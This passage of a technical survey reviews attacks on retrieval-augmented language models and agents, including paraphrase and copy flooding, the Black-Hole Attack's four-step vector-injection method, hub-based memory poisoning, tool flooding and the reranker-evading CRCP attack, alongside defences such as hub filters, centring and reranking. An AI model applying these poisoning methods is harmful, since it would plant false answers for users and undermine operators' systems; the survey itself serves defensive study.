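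This discount doesn't apply to paraphrases. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models given no conflicting information prefer a claim repeated in different words to the same amount of independent evidence, and step-by-step reasoning doesn't correct the preference. Models are more resistant to this repetition when sources openly contradict each other, but paraphrases still had a large effect on Lee and Kim's readers, who faced such a contradiction.

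The way systems present documents makes the problem worse. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that when one campaign spreads its message over many pages, a standard system gives the model each page as a separate contribution. The list does not show that the pages have a common origin.

Another reason may be that some passages support the wrong answer only vaguely. In a varied set, five other passages can make up for a vague one, but copying it gives six vague passages. That would help explain why copies led to so many other wrong answers. Lee and Kim inspected 100 of the released sets by hand, and 76 met their strictest standard of support for the wrong answer, so weak passages do occur. The test with copies doesn't separate this effect from discounting, and it covers only one reader.

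An experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) seems to contradict the result for copies. It gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, one attributed to a government body and the other to a social media user. The models generally favoured the government's table. When the social media table appeared twice, word for word, all 13 favoured that table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the second copy to a different user raised the shift only to 34 points. Naming both users above a single table, so that two sources agreed but no text was repeated, produced a shift of only 6 points, so the models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

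The two findings are compatible if one looks at the correct answers. In Lee and Kim's test, copies left slightly fewer correct answers than varied passages did (16.4% compared with 19.2%). The copies evidently influenced the model, but the lost answers became abstentions and unrelated errors. Schuster and colleagues tested models that had to choose between two answers, so any loss of confidence in one favored the other.

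An attacker who wants to plant a specific false answer gains a lot from varied wording, but one who only wants to suppress the correct answer can use copies of a passage, at least until the operator installs a duplicate filter. The filter catches copies easily but has trouble with varied passages.

### Adding a passage that casts doubt

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses five passages per question. Four support the false answer in different document styles and with different justifications. The fifth questions the kind of evidence that would support the correct answer, for example by suggesting that it has a narrow scope, and then reports a later check that favours the false answer. This passage never names the correct answer. The attacker must know the question and its correct answer, but doesn't need access to the retriever or the model.

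The attack had an average success rate of 67.4% on 100 HotpotQA questions, compared with 53.4% for PoisonedRAG. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in an undefended system and with eight defences. In a second test on NQ, the gain was smaller, from 54.1% to 60.6%.

Nearly all of the gain came from systems with defences. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on HotpotQA. Varied wording made no difference in that case, unlike in Lee and Kim's test, probably because the attacker's passages crowded out the correct ones. The attacker added five passages for a list with five places, and 98.4% of them reached it, so the model seldom received a correct passage. PoisonedRAG's passages are also not exact copies, so the contrast in wording was smaller than in Lee and Kim's test.

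Varying the passages helps the attack get past defences that group similar passages and discard them. Against one such filter, TrustRAG, it raised the average success rate from 2% to 29%. Replacing one supporting passage with the doubting passage also raised the average success rate, by 6 to 7 percentage points at every attack size from two to five passages.

The attack often succeeded without filling the whole list. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retriever with an older one, DPR, only 52% of the injected passages reached the list on HotpotQA, but the undefended models still gave the false answer to about 74% of questions. These are small models from 2024, and HotpotQA questions often need two documents, so losing either one can make the correct answer unreachable. A stronger model might give fewer false answers when half the list is legitimate documents.

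### Crowding without an attacker

Correct documents also fall off the list when nobody is attacking. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, show how this happens as a collection grows. Mainstream topics attract many documents, and a niche document that lies near one of them has to compete with all of these. Let f be the share of mainstream documents that lie closer to a niche query than its correct document does. In a collection with N mainstream documents, about N × f of them outrank the correct one, so it tends to drop out of a list of length L once

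N > L / f.

The same counting rule applies when a collection grows without an attacker. If one mainstream document in 10,000 lies closer to the query than the correct document, the correct document is at risk of dropping out of the top ten once there are more than 100,000 mainstream documents.

Ashrafi and Roth tested this by adding mainstream documents around a fixed niche group. For 100 Quora questions, each with one known duplicate, the retriever almost always ranked the duplicate first until there were about 25,000 other questions, but did so less than 60% of the time with 200,000. For film noir plots, the nearest plot was another noir less than 20% of the time after they added about 2,000 crime, action and thriller plots. This test is strict, since a user looking for film noir might be happy with a similar crime film. The decline on Quora was more gradual than the abrupt collapse their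 theory predicts. Returning up to ten results instead of one helped only modestly.

Crowding can also be nearly harmless. For each of 1,000 questions, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages and added up to 20 AI-written articles that combined material from those pages. With all 20 added, the articles made up 67% of the documents and held 81% of the places in BM25's top ten. Answer accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7%, because the articles generally repeated correct information from the pages they displaced. A high share of top results from one kind of source therefore does not prove that there is an attack or a problem.

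The clearest measurement of harmful crowding comes from *Financial Evidence Crowding* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions about company reports that specify details such as a period or a business segment. A retriever can barely distinguish a passage about the right company but the wrong year from the passage that answers the question.

They first built pairs of candidate pools with 30 wrong passages each. In one pool, the wrong passages contradicted a detail in the question, such as the year. In the other, they were equally similar to the question but contradicted nothing. The correct passage reached the top ten for 88.3% of questions when the wrong passages contradicted nothing and 73.6% when they contradicted the question. Its average rank was also more than three places lower with the contradictory passages.

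Zhou and colleagues then searched an ordinary index, with no passages added to mislead the retriever. Of 571 questions, 240 had a correct passage in the top ten, 184 had one between ranks 11 and 100, and 147 had none in the top 100. They applied a deletion test to the 184 near misses, removing every conflicting passage ranked above the correct one, leaving the rest in order, and checking whether the correct passage moved into the top ten. It did for 80 questions, or 43.5% of the near misses. Based on a separate check by human reviewers, an estimated 92.5% of these diagnoses were right.

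Pushing relevant passages down the list also affects the answers a model gives. When Zhou and colleagues trained a correction that moved such passages back up, without retrieving anything new, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 61.7% to 70.8% on one financial benchmark and from 67.4% to 70.4% on another.

Nobody had tampered with the financial index, yet 58% of questions had no correct passage in the top ten, so a missing passage is on its own very weak evidence of an attack.

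An operator could improve on the deletion test by removing every document from one publisher, or every document added since a certain date, and counting how many correct documents return to the list. In ordinary crowding, the competing documents usually come from many publishers and build up over time, whereas a flood comes from a few accounts or arrives within a short period, unless the attacker hides this.

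There will be false alarms, because honest documents can also crowd out the answer. In the financial data, the passages that do this often come from the same company's reports, which arrive in batches. These passages are true of another year or segment, whereas a flood of false passages gives a wrong answer to the question itself. This difference won't help against documents that only repeat the question, because they make no claim to check.

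The operator also needs to know which document is correct, so the test works only for questions with known answers. An attack on other questions would not change the test's results unless the planted documents also ranked highly for the tested questions.

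## Flooding a vector database without knowing the queries

The attacks described so far all use some knowledge of what users will ask. An attacker without this knowledge can look for places in the embedding space that lie close to almost any query. Li, Zhou and colleagues found such places at the centres of clusters of stored vectors. They call their method the Black-Hole Attack because vectors inserted there attract queries from all around.

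### Hubs

In a large collection of embeddings, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of far more points than the others are. This tendency, called hubness, is typical of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. In a search system, a natural hub is a document that appears in the results for many unrelated questions.

Attackers can also build hubs deliberately. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes universal hubs, which match queries of every kind, and narrower hubs, which match only queries about a chosen concept. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), one universal hub built from 100 sample queries ranked first for more than 21,000 image-search test queries, or 84% of them.

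Even so, a single hub can push out only the last item on each list. To flood a list for an unknown query, the attacker needs about k hubs near wherever the query falls.

### Why the centre is close to most points but empty

Suppose each coordinate of a vector varies independently around the centre with a variance of 1. In d dimensions, a typical point's squared distance from the centre is about d. Two random points vary independently, so their variances add, and the squared distance between them is about 2d. A typical point is therefore about √2 times as far from another random point as it is from the centre.

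This holds in any number of dimensions, but with few dimensions some other point will lie much closer than average. The table shows approximate distances from a typical point in a cloud of one million.

| Dimensions | To the centre | To a random other point | To the nearest other point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 768 | 28 | 39 | 35 |

In 768 dimensions, the random differences largely average out, so nearly all distances between points are about the same. Even a point's nearest neighbour among a million is further away than the centre. The same averaging puts almost every point about 28 from the centre, and the closest of the million is about 24 away, so the area around the centre is empty.

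Li, Zhou and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. They assume that the n stored vectors come from a Gaussian distribution, which may vary more in some directions than in others. Let m₁ be the total variance over all directions, m₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main axes, and L the largest variance in any direction. Then a given vector is closer to the average of all the vectors than to any other stored vector, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

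2 (m₁ − 2√(m₂ t₂)) > (1 − 1/n) (m₁ + 2√(m₂ t₁) + 2 L t₁),

where t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ).

The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance to the nearest other vector, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centre. Without the correction terms, the condition is 2m₁ > m₁. The corrections are small when many directions have similar variance. They grow only with the logarithm of n, so adding vectors fills the space very slowly.

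For a million vectors with 768 dimensions, Li, Zhou and colleagues estimated m₁ = 1.396, m₂ = 0.00331 and L = 0.0108 from real embeddings. The condition holds for these values, because its left side is 1.83 and its right side is 1.70. They give δ as 0.1, but their values of t₁ and t₂ correspond to 0.05, so the theorem would imply that at least 95% of the vectors are closer to the centre than to any neighbour.

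Real embeddings fall well short of that. When Li, Zhou and colleagues embedded HotpotQA documents with three BGE models, the centre was the nearest point for 99% of vectors in small databases, but for only 39% to 66% in a database of 100,000. This is probably because documents about the same subject lie much closer together than the theorem's Gaussian model allows.

However, each topic has its own centre. When the researchers divided the database into clusters of about 100 vectors, a cluster's centre was nearer to a document than any other stored vector was more than 84% of the time by straight-line distance and more than 74% of the time by cosine distance. The results were nearly the same for queries, although the researchers hadn't used them to compute the centres.

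### The attack

The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Obtain vectors from the target database, or a substitute for them.
2. Group the vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a set number of centres.
3. Average the vectors in each cluster to find its centre.
4. Insert new vectors very close to each centre, in proportion to the cluster's size, and attach harmful text to them.

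With one centre for the whole database, attacker vectors filled about 30% of top-ten places at an injection rate of 1% (one malicious vector for every 100 legitimate ones). With a centre for each cluster, they filled between 53% and 77%, depending on the dataset. The paper's text gives a figure of roughly 80%, which fits the results of an earlier version better.

Clusters help because vectors are, on average, closer to their topic's centre than to the centre of the whole database. If the average cosine between two vectors in a large group is s, their average cosine with the group's centre is √s. Suppose s is 0.25 for the whole database and 0.6 within one topic. The global centre then has an average cosine of 0.5 with the stored vectors, and the topic's centre has 0.77 with the vectors in its topic. If a query has these cosines with the two centres, a legitimate document with a cosine of 0.70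 to the query ranks above the global centre but below the topic's.

The vectors at one centre are almost identical, so they usually outrank an honest document together or not at all. If there are at least k of them, the counting rule reduces to whether the correct document is closer to the query than the centre, which is the average of the document's whole topic. If the centre is closer, the document drops off the list, whatever its clean rank.

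Cosine similarity gives somewhat more protection than straight-line distance because it ignores a vector's length. An average of many vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves, which brings it closer to all of them in straight-line distance. In an earlier version of the paper, occupancy on MSMARCO was 97% with straight-line distance and 81% with cosine similarity.

### Four levels of access

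Li, Zhou and colleagues consider attackers with different amounts of access.

| What the attacker has | Where the centres come from | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| An export of the whole database | All stored vectors | Few outsiders can obtain one |
| An export of part of it | A sample of the stored vectors | Accuracy of the centres; a 10% sample gave more than half the occupancy of a full export |
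| The same embedding model, but no export | Public collections of queries | Real queries must resemble the public ones |
| A public dataset with ready-made vectors | The dataset's own vectors | Someone must download and use the altered copy |

In the first three cases, the attacker must also be able to write vectors to the database, for example with stolen credentials. Exports are plausible because the major vendors' databases return readable vectors to anyone with access, although the vendors encrypt the disk and the connection.

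The public-query version needs the least knowledge of the target database. It works because queries from different sources have similar forms, such as short questions or names, and so tend to fall in the same regions of the embedding space, while documents occupy somewhat different regions. Centres built from other people's queries can therefore be closer to the real queries than centres built from the target's own documents, so a full export of the database isn't always the most effective source.

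Li, Zhou and colleagues report that an attacker doesn't need to guess accurately what users will ask. But the method still depends on real queries falling near the public ones, and in some collections they may not. In ArguAna, for example, each query is a whole argument, and queries average 193 words, compared with 167 for the documents (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*). An attacker would learn little about where such queries lie from centres built from short questions.

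A small collection also limits how many centres an attacker can flood. SciFact has 5,183 documents, so a 1% budget allows 52 vectors, enough to fill the top-ten lists around only five centres.

The attacker also has to use the same version of the embedding model as the database. When Li, Zhou and colleagues embedded the same queries with two versions of BGE and searched the same database, only 48% to 64% of the top ten results matched, and with two versions of GTE, none did.

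### Results by dataset and model

In the paper's current version, with exact search and a 1% injection rate, attacker vectors take 68–77% of the top ten places on HotpotQA and 30–55% on MSMARCO, depending on the embedding model. The earlier version used samples of 100,000 vectors from each dataset, divided into 100 clusters, and reported higher rates. Each cell below gives the earlier version's occupancy, then its exposure.

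| Embedding model | HotpotQA | MSMARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94% / 100% | 81% / 95% | 83% / 94% |
| BGE | 95% / 99% | 71% / 88% | 81% / 92% |
| GTE | 73% / 87% | 58% / 77% | 65% / 80% |

The two sets of results come from different experiments, so only comparisons within each are reliable. In both, HotpotQA was easier to flood than MSMARCO, possibly because HotpotQA questions combine facts from several articles, so no single passage matches them closely. MSMARCO passages often answer a web search directly, which gives them a better chance of ranking above a centre. MSMARCO was also among the harder collections to attack with Chang and colleagues' trigger fragments.

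Retrieving longer lists didn't weaken the attack much. In the 100,000-vector test on HotpotQA, each cluster centre received about ten malicious vectors, yet the attacker held 80% of the places in a top-50 list, or about 40. Malicious vectors from at least four clusters must therefore often have outranked the honest documents. Lengthening the list from ten to 50 would normally force an attacker to add 40 more well-placed items per query, but here vectors meant for neighbouring topics supply most of them.

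The attack depends on high-dimensional text embeddings. On three older collections of vectors, with 96 to 128 dimensions, occupancy was only 11% to 26%. Fewer dimensions would explain this, but those vectors also have a different distribution because they don't come from modern language models.

Occupancy doesn't measure how often the correct document was crowded out of the results, which depends on where it ranked. A test with LongRAG, a question-answering system, gives a better idea of the harm. The attack cut its F1 score, which measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA and from 46.3 to 23.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the score fell from 20.9 to 3.2. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model answered some questions from memory, which would explain why the first two scores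 only halved.

### How many vectors is 1%?

Li, Zhou and colleagues call the number of injected vectors small, which is fair as a proportion but much less so as a count. The next table combines their occupancy figures with the full dataset sizes from *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) and from Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas. It assumes one vector per passage.

| Dataset | Passages | 1% of them | Occupancy at 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 1.5% |
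|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 52,333 | 41% | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| MSMARCO | 8,841,823 | 88,418 | 15% | 41% | 55% | 55% |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 26,815 | 17% | 42% | 53% | 53% |

The Black-Hole Attack needs many vectors because it doesn't know the queries and so has to cover every topic in the database. Flooding the full HotpotQA database at a 1% rate takes 52,333 malicious vectors, and even a 0.1% rate takes more than 5,000. On MSMARCO, nearly 9,000 vectors fill only 15% of top-k places. ToolFlood, by comparison, added 145 tools to dominate most requests for a single kind of task.

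The results stop improving at about 1%, probably because the top-ten list is already nearly full of malicious vectors. In the current version, most clusters contain between 500 and 1,000 vectors, so at 1% each receives five to ten malicious ones. With some from neighbouring clusters, that is roughly enough to fill the list. Any more at the same centre would only displace other malicious vectors.

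So the number of malicious vectors an attacker needs depends on the number of clusters multiplied by the list length. The earlier version's 100 clusters and lists of ten required 1,000 vectors, which happened to be 1% of the database. If an attacker keeps clusters the same size in a larger database, the number of clusters and the number of malicious vectors both grow in proportion to the database.

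Tens of thousands of vectors would be hard to hide if an attacker added them through an ordinary submission form, but the number hardly matters if the attacker uploads an altered copy of a public dataset. For example, Supabase has published a dataset of a million DBpedia entries already embedded with an OpenAI model.

### Writing a vector is easier than writing the text for it

In an ordinary document system, the attacker controls the text but not the vector that the operator's embedding model makes from it. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) treats this as the normal case, since most poisoning happens through text posted to sites such as Wikipedia or public code repositories.

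In the Black-Hole Attack, Li, Zhou and colleagues compute each malicious vector by adding a little random noise to a centre, then attach whatever text they like. They skip the step of producing text whose own embedding falls at the centre. Their occupancy figures therefore apply to databases that accept vectors from outside, and provide little evidence about those that embed every document themselves.

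Other experiments suggest that attackers can write suitable text, but that it is less effective. HotFlip replaces one token at a time, guided by the embedding model's gradients. In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), text made this way reached an average cosine of 0.86 with the vector the attacker wanted. If the error is unrelated to the query, such text keeps about 86% of the ideal vector's similarity to that query. In the example above, the topic centre's similarity of 0.77 would fall to 0.67, below the honest document's 0.70.

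Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas came closest to a text version of the attack. They clustered a collection's documents and used HotFlip to write a passage aimed at each cluster's centre, without using any queries. With Contriever as the retriever, adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection put at least one of them in the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both ArguAna and FiQA. That is about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA, which contains 57,638 financial texts, so most of the top 20 results were still genuine documents. The passages had almost no effect on two other families of retrievers, DPR and Dragon+.

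Contriever was vulnerable largely because of how it scored documents. In that experiment, it ranked them by dot product, which favors long vectors as well as similar directions. The malicious passages written for ArguAna had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. Cosine similarity would remove this advantage because it ignores vector length.

Time is another obstacle. The researchers' faster version of HotFlip took 15 minutes to generate a passage on one GPU, so 52,333 passages would take about 18 months. Passages generated for one retriever also rarely worked on another.

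Real text can sometimes displace useful items without being optimised. Root (2026), in *Hub-based memory poisoning*, attacked the memory of an AI agent, a database of past conversations that the agent searches before it replies. Root selected up to k real conversations close to natural hubs, without knowing future questions or writing vectors directly. These conversations displaced useful memories and lowered the agent's overall performance. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, identified a single text that acts as a hub in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together. Both papers show that text can reach hub regions, but neither shows text filling most top-k lists in a large document collection.

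Operators can also check for a mismatch between vector and text by running a record's text through the embedding model and comparing the result with the stored vector. If 1% of a dataset's vectors are false, a random check of 500 records has a 99% chance of including at least one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues discuss a more expensive remedy, embedding the whole collection again with a new model. They estimate a cost of $166 to $1,079 for 138 million MSMARCO documents, depending on the OpenAI model, and consider this too expensive to do often. But an operator who imports a public dataset could replace its vectors once, before using it, and those prices are modest for a collection of that size. Replacing the vectors stops the attack unless the attached text itself produces a vector near the centre.

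### Correcting for hubs

Some methods try to reduce hubness by transforming the embedding space. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested four in the earlier version of their paper, using Contriever and exact search. Centring subtracts the average vector and scales each result to length 1. Z-score normalisation rescales every dimension to the same average and spread. TCPR removes the part of a query that points towards the centre of its retrieved neighbours. The fourth method, noHub, computes new embeddings that are spread more evenly but still keep similar items together.

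The table gives attacker occupancy with each method, followed in brackets by the share of the original top ten results that the system still returns when nobody is attacking.

| Method | HotpotQA | MSMARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 83% (100%) |
| Z-score normalisation | 83% (86%) | 65% (90%) | 69% (87%) |
| Centring | 2% (59%) | 12% (77%) | 10% (67%) |
| noHub | 1% (5%) | 14% (11%) | 47% (10%) |
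| TCPR | 0.1% (1%) | 0.1% (2%) | 0.1% (1%) |

TCPR keeps nearly every malicious vector out, but it also loses almost all the original results, so the search no longer works. Centring is the only one of the four that might be practical, though it still replaces between a quarter and two-fifths of the results. Some of the replacements may be just as useful, since the measure compares the new list with the old one without testing whether either contains the answer. An operator would need to measure answer accuracy before deciding whether to use centring.

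### Detecting and removing hubs

An operator can look for the few vectors that appear too often in search results instead of changing every vector. Li, Zhou and colleagues used 1% of the vectors in each cluster as test queries and counted how often each stored vector appeared in the results. They found the median count among vectors that appeared at least once, and deleted any vector with more than twice that count.

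The filter cut occupancy from 94% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 1% on MSMARCO. On NQ it fell only from 83% to 32%, which the researchers attribute to a larger number of natural hubs in that dataset. On clean databases, the filter removed about 0.1% of vectors and left more than 99% of the top ten results unchanged. It requires an extra round of searches, which takes a lot of computation in very large databases.

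The current version of the paper reports less favorable results, with detection working against some of the four kinds of access but failing against others. The filter is likely to be weak against the public-query version, whose vectors lie near queries. The filter's test queries are stored documents, which may rarely retrieve those vectors. An attacker can also manipulate the median. If malicious vectors outnumber the honest ones that the test queries retrieve, the median reflects the malicious vectors' own counts, so those counts don't stand out.

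The filter also leaves the malicious vectors in place until the next scan. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma test each document before it enters the database. They keep 5,571 sample queries and calculate how many would return the new document in their top ten results. If at least 0.07% would, the system sets the document aside for review. They chose this threshold so that it would flag about 1% of ordinary documents.

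The check caught every universal hub that the researchers wrote directly as a vector, and an average of 91% of hubs made of HotFlip text. But it also flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of legitimate documents that queries retrieve most often. These may be some of the most useful documents, and a reviewer would have to judge each one.

Such a check can't rule out a flood, but it sets a minimum size for one. If each malicious vector can appear for at most 0.07% of queries, an attacker needs at least 7.7 / 0.0007 = 11,000 vectors to fill 77% of the places in top-ten lists, provided the sample queries represent the real ones. That is 11% of the 100,000-document database that Pathak and Sharma used. In a database of several million documents, a 1% flood spread over thousands of small clusters could stay below the threshold.

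An attacker targeting a single question faces no such minimum. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), Pathak and Sharma placed ten documents around one query. Each was relevant to too few of the sample queries to count as a hub, but together they took all ten places in its results. When the researchers wrote the documents as ordinary text, with the question's terms followed by a false claim, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated the claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

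Before anyone searches, such a group looks like a legitimate batch of documents on a narrow subject. The best classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained caught only 4.2% of the attacks when they allowed it to stop 1% of legitimate uploads. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that also used data on the demand for each query caught all of them.

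## Reranking, hybrid search and combining answers across documents

An operator who can't keep a flood out of the collection can still sort through what the retriever returns. A reranker reorders a long candidate pool, hybrid search merges a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking, and aggregation methods have the model answer from each document separately before comparing the answers. All three start from items a retriever has already found, so none can restore a correct item that never entered the candidate pool.

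### How deep the candidate pool must be

The counting rule also gives the depth a pool needs. An item of clean rank r falls to rank r + m when m injected items outrank it, and m can't exceed the injection budget B. The item therefore always stays in a pool of size K if

r + B ≤ K.

With a pool of K = 50 tools, a tool that ranks 3rd before the attack is guaranteed to stay in the pool when 30 tools are injected, because it can fall no lower than rank 33. The same guarantee holds for up to 47 injected tools. With 100, the tool could fall as far as rank 103, but it leaves the pool only if at least 48 of them outrank it for a given request.

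The flood against any one request may be well below the worst case, because the attacker spreads the budget over many requests. In Jawad and Brunel's language-study example, injected tools filled the top five. When the researchers instead used MMR, a rule that favours varied results, to pick five tools from a pool of 50, the honest MemoryTool came second. MMR could pick it only if it was already in the pool, so at most 49 of the 145 injected tools outranked it.

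*TRIS* (2026) describes a defence for document collections that reorders the pool of retrieved documents. On a poisoned version of NQ, an attacker's document ranked first for every question. Recall of correct documents was zero in the top five but 68% in the top 50, so reordering those 50 could recover at most 68%. The defence brought top-five recall back to its level before the attack.

Depth also matters when a defence deletes suspicious documents, because other documents have to replace them. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test on questions for which an attack had produced the false answer. After a filter deleted the planted passages, the model answered only 21.0% of these questions correctly and gave some other wrong answer to 60.8%. Refilling the list from further down the ranking raised the correct share to 40.2%. The test favoured the defence because the researchers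 had put the planted passages only in the candidate pool, not in the index, so the deeper ranks were sure to be clean. In a real flood, the deeper ranks might also contain planted passages. In one test of the Black-Hole Attack, malicious vectors held about 40 of the first 50 places.

### What a longer top-k list costs each side

An operator could skip the extra sorting step and show the model more results. Jawad and Brunel used ToolBench to measure how this affects the attack. They varied the quota of covering tools per request and tested each flood on lists of five and ten tools, with GPT-4o-mini as the selector.

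| Quota | Tools injected | Domination, k = 5 | Selection, k = 5 | Domination, k = 10 | Selection, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18% | 70% | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 59 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 66% |
| 5 | 145 | 82% | 92% | 52% | 80% |
| 10 | 311 | 90% | 93% | 82% | 90% |

The attacker needs roughly twice as many tools when the list is twice as long, with 145 tools dominating 82% of five-place lists and 311 dominating the same share of ten-place lists. (The main results give 91% for 145 tools with the same retriever and list length. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so comparisons within the table are safer.) Raising the quota by one took about 30 more tools throughout. If that rate continued, covering every request 50 times, enough to crowd honest tools out of a 50-tool pool, would take about 1,500 tools for one kind of task. The true number could be lower because tools aimed at neighbouring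 requests also fill places. This spillover let a flood built for five places dominate 52% of ten-place lists.

Lengthening the list helps the operator less than the domination rates suggest. With 145 injected tools, going from five places to ten cut domination by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini still picked an attacker's tool for 80% of requests. The longer list often contained a legitimate tool that the agent didn't pick. Longer lists also use more of the context window and give a single persuasive item, such as ToolHijacker's, a better chance of getting in. Retrieving many candidates and then cutting them to a short final list avoids both problems, provided that the method for choosing the final items is reliable.

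### How a cross-encoder judges an item

An embedding retriever is fast because the operator can compute the item vectors in advance, but it never compares a request and an item word by word. A cross-encoder scores an item's relevance by reading it together with the request as a single text, so each word of the request can affect how the model processes each word of the item. It has to run again on every item for each new request, which makes it too slow for a whole collection but manageable for a pool of a few hundred. In one of Lee and Kim's two retrieval systems, a small cross-encoder with about 23 million parameters scores 200 passages per question.

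This closer reading helps most against items whose embeddings are near the request but whose text doesn't answer it. For example, if the question is how many episodes a television season has, a planted document that only repeats the question lies very close to it in the embedding space. A cross-encoder trained on questions paired with useful passages can score that document lower because the number is missing. This training doesn't help against a fluent passage that gives the wrong number, because the reranker scores only relevance, and the true and false passages both answer the question.

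The counting rule applies again to the reranker's scores. Suppose k = 5, 30 injected tools have entered the pool, and the reranker ranks the correct tool above every other legitimate one. The correct tool reaches the final list only if at most four injected tools score higher, so the reranker must place at least 26 of the 30 below it. With 100 injected tools in a larger pool, it must place at least 96 below. A deeper pool lets the correct tool reach the reranker despite a larger flood, but the reranker must then score almost all the injected tools below it.

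### Rerankers against several injected items

Lee and Kim's false passages are fluent. Each question had six of them in a pool of 200 passages, or 3%, yet the cross-encoder left an average of 3.75 in the top ten. It ranked them above most honest passages, presumably because few of those answered the question. The researchers' other system reranks 1,000 passages with ColBERTv2, which compares texts using a vector for each word. It left an average of 4.0 in the top ten. Since six passages could not fill ten places, we can infer little from these results about what would happen with 20 or 50.

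Larger rerankers don't seem immune. *VerTox* tests RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a large language model, with up to ten adversarial documents per query. Under the largest attack, RankLLaMA kept slightly better ranking quality than the other models, but its quality declined in the same pattern as theirs. However, ranking quality alone doesn't show how many correct items were pushed out of the top k.

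A reranker can help the attacker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compares seven prompt-injection attacks with and without reranking, each with one attacked document per list. When the reranker reordered the same ten documents, it moved the attacked document up in every case, and average attack success rose by 16.5%. Four of the attacks reached an average rank of about 3. The three gradient-based attacks, which often produce unnatural text, reached only rank 7 or 8 and gained much less. Keeping only the reranked top five reversed part of the increase, lowering success by 4.6% on average.

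Attackers can also prepare for a particular reranker. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested an attack that plants one fluent document per question. Combining defences, including reranking, hybrid retrieval and separate processing of passages, lowered the attack's success on NQ from 57.5% to 25.6% but made the system six times slower. When the attacker optimised the document against the system's own reranker, its rate of reaching the top ten recovered by 6.2%. Because the attack used only one document per question, these results don't show how well reranking filters out many planted documents at once.

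### An attack adapted to chunking and reranking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest success for reranking among published results in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. They argue that most studies of poisoned documents use a simplified system that retrieves whole documents and passes them straight to the model. Many real systems first cut documents into short chunks and later rerank the chunks they retrieve. They reran three published attacks with both steps added, using chunks of 128 to 512 characters and two rerankers, MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base. They then built their own attack, CRCP, to get past both steps. The table gives the range of success rates over three datasets and six language models.

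| Attack | Retrieval only | Chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The extra steps also recovered some of the lost accuracy. Under PoisonedRAG, GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ was 32.6% in the simple system and 40.3% in the full one, compared with 45.1% without an attack.

This comparison adds both steps at once, so the result can't be attributed to the reranker alone. Nie and colleagues attribute much of the failure to chunking, which can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that makes the false claim. To measure this, they divide the similarity between the question and the best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. For PoisonedRAG with 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.32, far below the 0.70 that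 a chunk needed to get through reranking reliably. The low median is puzzling because, in the version of PoisonedRAG they used, each document normally opens with the question itself. The first chunk should therefore contain most or all of a short question and match it at least as well as the whole document does.

Chunking would not help against a flood of tools, because a tool description is usually only a sentence or two. An attacker flooding a document collection can also avoid chunking by writing short passages.

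In CRCP, GPT-4o first writes an encyclopedic-style passage that answers the question falsely. The attacker then replaces words to jointly improve the passage's similarity to the question, the reranker's score, the coherence of each chunk, and stability when the chunk boundaries move. The attacker needs open models similar to the target's, or at least access to a reranker's scores. With GPT-4o on NQ, the full method had a success rate of 92.2%, compared with 14.2% when optimising only similarity to the question. Leaving out the reranker's score gave 55.8%, and leaving out coherence gave 43.4%. The paper's text describes the reranker's score as the most important component and reports a 19-point loss from omitting coherence, but the table implies a loss of 49 points. In either case, the attack needs text that reads as a direct answer.

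CRCP was weakest with small chunks and a method that computes embeddings from the whole document before splitting it, but it still succeeded for at least 70% of questions.

Nie and colleagues don't state how many documents they added per question, so we can't tell from their results whether the added documents pushed the correct ones out of the top k or persuaded the model despite them. Their results do show how a flood could get through a reranker. An attacker who can write one passage that the reranker scores highly can use a language model to generate several more, and once k of them outscore the correct passage, it drops out of the final list.

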